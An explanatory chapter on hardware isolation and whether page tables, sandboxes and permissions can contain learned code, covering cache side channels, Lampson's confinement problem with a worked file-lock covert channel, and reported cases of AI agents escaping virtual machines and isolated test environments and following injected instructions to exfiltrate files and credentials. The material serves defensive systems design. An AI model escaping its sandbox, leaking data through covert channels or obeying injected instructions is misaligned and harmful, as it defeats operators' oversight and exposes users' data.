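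The kernel can divide a large shared cache between programs by choosing which frames each one gets. In a 2 MB cache with 16 ways, where the position is taken directly from address bits, each way holds 128 KB, or 32 pages. Frames therefore fall into 32 *colours*, given by the remainder when the frame number is divided by 32, and frames of different colours never share a cache position. The payroll program's frame 0x2A7 has colour 7, and P's four frames have colours 16, 16, 19 and 20. If the kernel gives P only colours 16 to 31 and the payroll program only colours 0 to 15, neither can push the other's data out of the cache, but each can use only half of the cache and half of the machine's memory.

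The two programs take turns with a core's private caches, TLB and branch predictors, so the kernel resets these whenever it switches between them. Three further measures deal with less obvious leaks:

- The reset takes longer if the previous program modified a lot of cached data, so the kernel always waits for the longest possible time. If that is 30 microseconds and turns last 10 milliseconds, the wait takes 0.3% of the core's time.
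- System calls leave traces of the kernel's own code and data in the cache, so each program gets a separate copy of most of the kernel.
- The kernel delays interrupts from one program's devices until that program's turn.

This works only if the processor can reset all the relevant state, and Ge and colleagues found that the Intel and Arm chips they examined could not reset all of it. Researchers later added a single reset instruction to Ariane, the open RISC-V core, which closed all five timing channels they had measured and needed very little extra hardware. Colouring does not divide the shared connection to memory, so programs running at the same time on different cores can still slow each other down when they use it.

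### Contracts for what a chip may leak

Software developers cannot defend against leaks that the manual does not mention. A *leakage contract* adds them to the manual's promises. Guarnieri and colleagues gave a general definition in 2021. For a program p and a starting state s, let C(p, s) be the list of events that the contract allows to leak, such as the addresses of loads. Let H(p, s) be everything an attacker can observe on the real chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every pair of states s and t:

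C(p, s) = C(p, t) implies H(p, s) = H(p, t)

In other words, if the permitted leaks do not distinguish two secrets, nothing else about the chip does either.

Suppose the photo application's bounds check runs from two states that differ only in the password. A strict contract lists only addresses from the program's official path. The out-of-range read is not on that path, so both states produce the same list. If the chip speculates past the check, the cache differs between the two states, and the chip violates the contract. A weaker contract also lists addresses from mispredicted paths. The lists now differ, so the chip complies, and the application's developers know that they have to prevent the leak themselves.

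Behrens proposes a coarser contract, the *unmapped speculation contract*, which even older processors might satisfy. Under this contract, physical memory that no current or earlier page table maps cannot affect the microarchitecture. On chips with L1TF, a frame also counts as mapped if its number remains in a page-table entry marked absent. Behrens used the contract to design Ward, a kernel that handles many system calls with page tables that map only the calling process's data. Speculation during these calls therefore cannot leak other processes' data, so Ward skips many of the slow mitigations until it needs the full tables. This removed up to half of the mitigations' overhead on older processors.

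Chip makers do not generally publish detailed contracts, so researchers have to test for violations. Revizor, a tool developed at Microsoft and several universities, runs random programs and looks for pairs of states that should be indistinguishable under the contract but can be told apart on the chip. Such tests can reveal violations but cannot prove that a chip has none. Revizor's developers used it to rediscover Spectre, and later tests of this kind uncovered leaks in AMD processors that the company disclosed in 2025.

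### Hardware leaks compared with software flaws

Software flaws are usually an easier way out of a virtual machine than hardware attacks. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes PwnEscape, an October 2026 flaw that let a guest read host memory by sending a malformed 28-byte packet. The host checked the packet's header, changed it on the guest's instructions, and then relied on the earlier check. The researcher who found the flaw also used it to change kernel memory. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* reports another flaw, Januscape, in code that runs mainly when one virtual machine contains another. The hardware attacks VMScape and L1TF are slower, work only on certain processors and can only read data.

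But a flawed processor stays in service for years, whereas a patch removes a software flaw completely. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types, and 4 of Google's 20 Intel types, might still use chips with the L1TF flaw. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of experiments. Spying on caches causes no faults and makes no unusual system calls, so a victim may never find out.

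The threat also depends on who runs the machine. In SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*, the L1TF researchers say that ordinary users probably have little to fear, but that cloud providers run strangers' code on shared hardware. Anyone who runs P beside valuable secrets is in the same position as those providers. On a standard Linux host, fixing kernel flaws promptly will usually prevent more harm than adding further defences against speculation. Removing P's network card and most of its system calls closes the route that PwnEscape used, but P can still time its own loads. Running P on a separate computer that holds no secrets prevents it from learning any through those timings.

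## Whether hardware separation can contain learned code

Earlier sections assumed that program P came from a stranger, but a machine-learning model could also have written it. *Learned code* is behaviour that comes from training rather than from a human programmer. The term can mean a model's weights, a program that a model writes, or an agent that uses a model to act through tools. Hardware checks apply to all three, but they protect least against an agent, because it can do harm with authority that somebody gave it.

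### Weights, generated programs and agents

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. People write an ordinary program, the *inference engine*, that reads the weights from a file and combines them with numbers representing the input. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model on its own as a function that turns a sequence of tokens (word fragments) into probabilities for the next token, with no side effects. The processor executes the engine's instructions, not the weights, which are data like the image that P decompresses.

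A model runs inside an inference engine, so the engine's page tables limit the memory that the model can reach. The kernel can also set the no-execute bit on the pages that hold the weights. If the engine uses a GPU, the GPU's page tables and the IOMMU restrict the memory that the GPU can access. All this assumes that the engine handles the weights as data, but some model file formats can also contain commands that run when a program loads the file, and a malformed file may exploit a bug in the loading code. An operator who downloads a stranger's model should therefore confine the engine too.

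A program that a model writes is an ordinary untrusted program. If a user asks a model for an image decompressor and the model produces P, then P consists of normal instructions, so processor modes, page tables, the timer and the IOMMU all apply to it. Operators already treat generated programs this way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that code run by its Claude model in the claude.ai chat service executes in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. Kubernetes manages containers across many machines, and Podala Narasimha describes a project for it that keeps sandboxes ready in advance for uses such as running code from language models.

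An *agent* is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for its next action and carries out that action with tools, such as a command line or an e-mail account. Suppose a company gives an agent an e-mail account and the password to its payroll database so that it can answer employees' questions about their pay. If the agent e-mails everybody's salary to one employee, no hardware check fails, because each load and store is legal. The database also accepts the password, and the mail server accepts the message.

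Li and colleagues titled their paper *Ring-0 by Default* because an agent has no lower privilege level for untrusted text. The title is figurative, since an agent normally runs in user mode with the rights of the person who started it. They checked current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full equivalent and 65 were missing, most of them protections.

The no-execute bit is one mechanism that has no equivalent inside a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. A web page can therefore contain text that the model follows as if the user had written it, a problem called *prompt injection*. The processor handles both kinds of text as numbers in data pages.

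| Learned code | What the processor executes | Hardware checks that apply | What they leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The inference engine | The engine's page tables, the no-execute bit, the GPU's page tables and the IOMMU | The content of the model's answers |
| A program that a model writes | The program's own instructions | Processor modes, page tables, the timer and the IOMMU | Requests to the kernel and the content of permitted output |
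| An agent with tools | The agent, its tools and any programs it starts | The same checks, for each process on the local machine | How the agent uses its accounts, and what happens on other computers |

### The argument for containment

The argument that hardware separation can contain P has five premises:

1. P affects the machine only by executing instructions.
2. The system checks every access that results.
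3. The checks work correctly.
4. Privileged software does not misuse its powers on P's behalf.
5. The output that P is permitted to produce does no harm.

Suppose P caused harm outside its protection domain. By premise 1, the harm began with instructions that P executed. By premises 2 and 3, those instructions did not reach any memory or device that the system denied to P. The harm must then have come either from something that privileged software did for P, which premise 4 rules out, or from P's permitted output, which premise 5 rules out.

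None of the premises depends on who or what wrote the program P. Schroeder and Saltzer wanted access controls "effective against arbitrary machine language programs", and concluded that the hardware had to validate every reference. The hardware compares each address with a list of permissions in the same way whether a student, an expert attacker or a model wrote the program.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this reasoning to models. It assumes nothing about a model's inherent behaviour, and its security requirements are the same whether a forbidden action results from an attacker's manipulation, an error or the model's own objectives. An operator can therefore confine a model without first establishing whether it is well behaved, which nobody can yet do reliably by examining its weights.

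### Influence without instructions

Weights are consistent with premise 1, which concerns only effects on the machine. Weights execute nothing, and the engine's instructions cause all of those effects. Different weights would make the engine produce different text, and a reader might act on that text, but this effect comes from the output, so it falls under premise 5.

Physical effects are a harder case. Meltdown relies on instructions the processor began and then discarded, and Rowhammer flips bits through ordinary accesses to neighbouring memory. Premise 1 holds despite both attacks if "executing" includes everything that happens in the chip when P runs, but it is false if the word covers only the effects listed in the processor's manual. The broader reading makes premises 2 and 3 harder to satisfy, because the checks must then cover cache contents, timing and electrical disturbance as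 well as addresses.

### Checks that an agent can go around

Page tables cover P's own loads and stores, and an IOMMU covers most device transfers. Access checks on an agent's tools can be less consistent. Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks applied to individual tools rather than the whole process, so a write that the file tool refused could go through the command line. This violates Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor, that the checker must always be in the path. All three agents also accepted a forged record in a saved session as a message from the user, so they did not reliably identify the source of a request.

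A check can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In one, the agent read the project's settings during start-up, and those settings could contain a command. Complete mediation explicitly includes start-up for this reason. Anthropic fixed the flaw by delaying the processing of settings until the user had agreed.

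On the local machine, designers can make premise 2 hold by moving the check to a boundary that every process has to cross. If the kernel applies a Landlock rule to the agent and everything it starts, it refuses the same access whether the request comes from the file tool or the command line. Anthropic has added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code that permits writing only in the user's workspace and blocks the network by default.

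A local kernel cannot check what a remote service does after accepting a request. For an agent that uses such services, premise 2 also depends on the services' own permission checks and on *proxies*, which are programs that examine outgoing requests.

### A program that searches for flaws

Premises 3 and 4 are both claims that something contains no exploitable errors. If either is false, P still has to find an error and use it. A clumsy decompressor is very unlikely to produce by accident a sequence of system calls that exploits a kernel flaw, whereas a skilled attacker may look for such a sequence. The origin of P therefore affects how likely it is to get past an incorrect check, though not whether the check is correct.

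Suppose P can reach ten exploitable flaws and has a 1% chance of finding each one in the time available. If these chances are independent, P finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a more capable author raises the chance for each flaw to 20%, the probability becomes 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the same sandbox would now usually fail. Removing nine of the ten flaws would reduce the probability to 20%.

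Real kernels probably contain many flaws. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. For the 24 million lines of Linux 6.4, that would mean 24,000 to 72,000 bugs. Even allowing for improvements in code quality since the rule was devised, Heiser expects thousands of bugs in any mainstream operating system. Only some of these bugs affect security, and P can reach only some of those.

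Models have become good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. In May 2026, Calif published an AI audit of the FreeBSD kernel that found 15 bugs, including one that allowed an escape from FreeBSD's hypervisor. The agent in Dinaburg's tests used new flaws in its third escape.

So far, premise 4 looks weaker than premise 3. Dinaburg's agent also tried to read the host's memory through hardware flaws, on a machine with the usual defences turned off, and found the method too unreliable. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test got out of an isolated environment in July 2026. The first failure was in an intermediary service the models were allowed to use, not in memory protection. Software errors were easier to exploit in these cases, but hardware errors may become more attractive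 as developers remove the software ones. OpenAI has since raised the security standards of its research environments, which it says came at great cost and delayed its research.

### Using the same abilities for proofs

Searching for bugs favours the attacker, even when defenders also use capable models, because the attacker needs only one bug that the defenders missed. A proof avoids this disadvantage because it covers every input, including ones nobody has thought of. Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software.

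Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that has 6,657 lines of code and runs on several cores. The researchers planned the proof and designed its main parts, in prompts about three times as long as their paper, and the agents helped write 1.6 million lines of proof. Nobody has to read those lines, because a separate program checks every step. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and took 102 days, including developing the method, compared with 11 person-years for seL4.

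The theorem applies to a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, including its page tables, TLBs, interrupts and device transfers. It shows that the kernel keeps its own data consistent even when a user runs an arbitrary unverified program. This supports premise 4 for any P, however capable its author. But the theorem does not prove that each process makes progress or that one process cannot obtain another's data.

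One team verifying 65 lines of code a day would need about 1,000 years to finish Linux 6.4, though many agents could work in parallel and the methods will probably improve.

Similar work now extends to hardware, which bears on premise 3. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher directed a group of AI agents for five weeks. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor design that went to a chip maker, with machine-checked verification for each link between these parts.

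A proof about a circuit's logic does not show that the finished chip behaves like the circuit under all physical conditions, including those that Rowhammer creates.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if the first four premises hold, P can do harm through what it sends out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a *customer* who runs somebody else's program, the *service*, on private data. Although the system prevents all unauthorised access, the service can still harm the customer by giving wrong results or by passing the data to the service's owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually leaves no evidence. Preventing such leaks is the *confinement problem*. Lampson wanted a solution that could confine any program, and accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement.

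Suppose P decompresses a hospital's private scans, and P's author wants copies. Lampson's examples suggest several ways to get them out:

- P remembers the data and returns it when the author next runs P.
- P writes the data to a permanent or temporary file that the author can read.
- P sends a message to a process that the author controls.
- P encodes the data in the bill for its services.
- P opens and closes a file so that the file's lock signals ones and zeros.
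- P varies how much it uses the processor and the disk, and another program measures how the machine slows down.

The file-lock method works even if P is only allowed to read files. Suppose the system blocks writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. P opens the file to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0. The author's program, the receiver, tries to open the same file for writing, and reads a 1 if it fails or a 0 if it succeeds. The two programs run at unpredictable times, so Lampson used two more files as signals. P locks one when a bit is ready, and the receiver locks the other when it has read the bit. They then release both before the next bit.

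Lampson sorted such leaks into three groups. *Storage channels* use system state that P can change and another program can read, including the state of a lock. *Legitimate channels* are outputs that P is supposed to produce, such as the bill. *Covert channels* are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too. Even a slow, noisy covert channel can carry data reliably with suitable encoding, as long as P has any measurable effect on the system.

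### Rules for confining a program

To prevent these leaks, a confined program must first be *memoryless*, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Lampson then considered *total isolation*, in which the program makes no calls to any other program. This would be sufficient but is impractical, because it rules out system calls, and even page faults and turns on the processor involve the supervisor. He replaced it with three rules:

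- *Transitivity*: if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined as well.
- *Masking*: the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels.
- *Enforcement*: the supervisor makes sure that what goes into the covert channels matches the caller's specification.

The hospital can mask the bill by calculating the charge from a published price list. P's author can refuse the job but cannot change the amount. The hospital might mask timing by specifying that every scan takes exactly 50 milliseconds. If P finishes in 30, the supervisor holds the result for another 20, so the time reveals nothing about the scan. The supervisor may also have to generate extra disk accesses to hide P's real ones.

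Lampson recognised that enforcement might take too many resources, and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative. Suppose the supervisor adds enough delay and noise to limit P to one bit per second. Leaking a 2 MB payroll file, which has 16 million bits, would take about 185 days, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. A capacity limit therefore protects large collections of data much better than it protects passwords and keys.

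The supervisor also has to know about every channel. Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Processor designers have since added caches, predictors and other shared parts that can serve as channels.

### What a permitted output can carry

Suppose the operator allows P to write 1,000 bytes a second to a network connection. P can then send 86.4 MB a day without breaking any rule. Sending the payroll file would take about 33 minutes. The page tables ensure that P reads only its own memory, and the kernel can enforce the rate, but the hardware does not distinguish an image from a salary list or a set of instructions.

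Nazaraliyev and colleagues found a covert channel between two GPU partitions that carried 8,500 bits a second, or about 92 MB a day. Closing such a channel does not reduce the possible leak by much if the operator never examines a permitted output of similar capacity.

Narrowing the output helps more. If a model sorts 10,000 scans a day into four categories, each answer needs only two bits, or 2,500 bytes a day in total. A trusted program can reject anything that is not one of the four labels. This leaves little room for leaking images, though a wrong label can still harm a patient. The harm an output can do also depends on how people and other programs use it.

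A model's output can also be another program. Lampson noted that confinement constrains a particular run of a program, not the program itself. If a developer copies a program out of an agent's sandbox and runs it with ordinary user rights, the sandbox no longer protects anything from it.

The xv6 theorem shows a limit of kernel proofs. The kernel remains safe when a user runs an unverified program in a sandbox, but the program can still access the console. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore leave console output unconstrained from when the program starts until the next restart. The program could, for example, print a false password prompt without violating the theorem.

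Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. A proxy let the virtual machine contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy allowed the upload because the service's address was on the approved list.

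Anthropic now treats permission to contact an address as permission to use every function available there. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own access token.

*Information flow control* addresses this problem more generally by labelling data and tracking where it goes. A system could label the payroll file as private, apply the same label to anything a program computes from it, and refuse to send labelled data outside the company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that this is difficult with language models because they mix all their inputs. After an agent has read one salary, the system may have to label everything the agent writes as private, including a harmless reply about the company's opening hours.

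### Configuration, smaller software or permissions

One view is that existing boundaries are good enough if operators configure them well. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor in its products have been dependable, and that its own custom proxy was the part that failed. Mature software has had years of attacks and repairs, so operators may do better to use it carefully than to write their own. Dinaburg's tests give this view some support. The agent that escaped from an ordinary virtual machine did not escape from Firecracker, though it froze the host. Dinaburg thought it might have escaped with more time.

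Good configuration cannot remove an unknown flaw, and Anthropic's experience covers only failures that somebody noticed. Operators also often make configuration mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of the few commands that P needs is safer, because it blocks any command its author forgot.

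Others think that the trusted software must be smaller or formally verified. Heiser compares a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, with a 4,775-line Linux driver for the same device. Smaller or verified software is the better defense if P is good at searching for flaws, because it removes flaws instead of relying on P not to find them.

A formally verified kernel such as seL4 is also harder to adopt. The seL4 proofs currently cover only single-core configurations, and a company whose agents compile software and browse the web would need a great deal of code besides the kernel, though it could keep much of that code outside the trusted computing base. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) propose hardware-backed isolation designed for AI systems, but Airlock does not cover misuse of services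 that the agent is authorised to use.

For agents, permissions on tools may matter more than the memory boundary. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request appeared to come from the user, so the model had little reason to refuse it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses available to the agent would have stopped the attack. A proof that the kernel was correct would not have helped, because the attack did not rely on a kernel flaw.

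Asking the user to approve each action is a weak form of permission. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as requests increased. Its operating-system sandbox cut requests by 84%, because the agent no longer needed to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe.

Written policies are harder to define for an agent than for a phone app. An app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task changes with each conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes turning a request in ordinary language into exact permissions as an open research problem. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and found that none of the access-control papers in the review addressed this.

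As Rashidi notes, researchers have almost never compared isolation designs with permission systems on the same benchmark, so no measurements show which prevents more harm. Which deserves more effort depends on the kind of learned code. For a generated program like P, which needs one input and one output, a well-configured microVM removes most of the risk, and smaller or verified software reduces what is left. For an agent with access to accounts and private data, permissions deserve more of the effort, because the agent can do serious damage without escaping its sandbox.

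Permissions also depend on the memory boundary. The company with the payroll agent could replace the agent's database password with a tool that returns only the salary of the employee who is asking. The agent could then no longer e-mail everybody's salary to one person, whatever text it had read. But the tool still needs the password. If the tool runs as a separate process, the agent's page tables do not map the memory that holds the password. If it runs inside the agent's process, any program the agent loads there can read the password and query the whole database.
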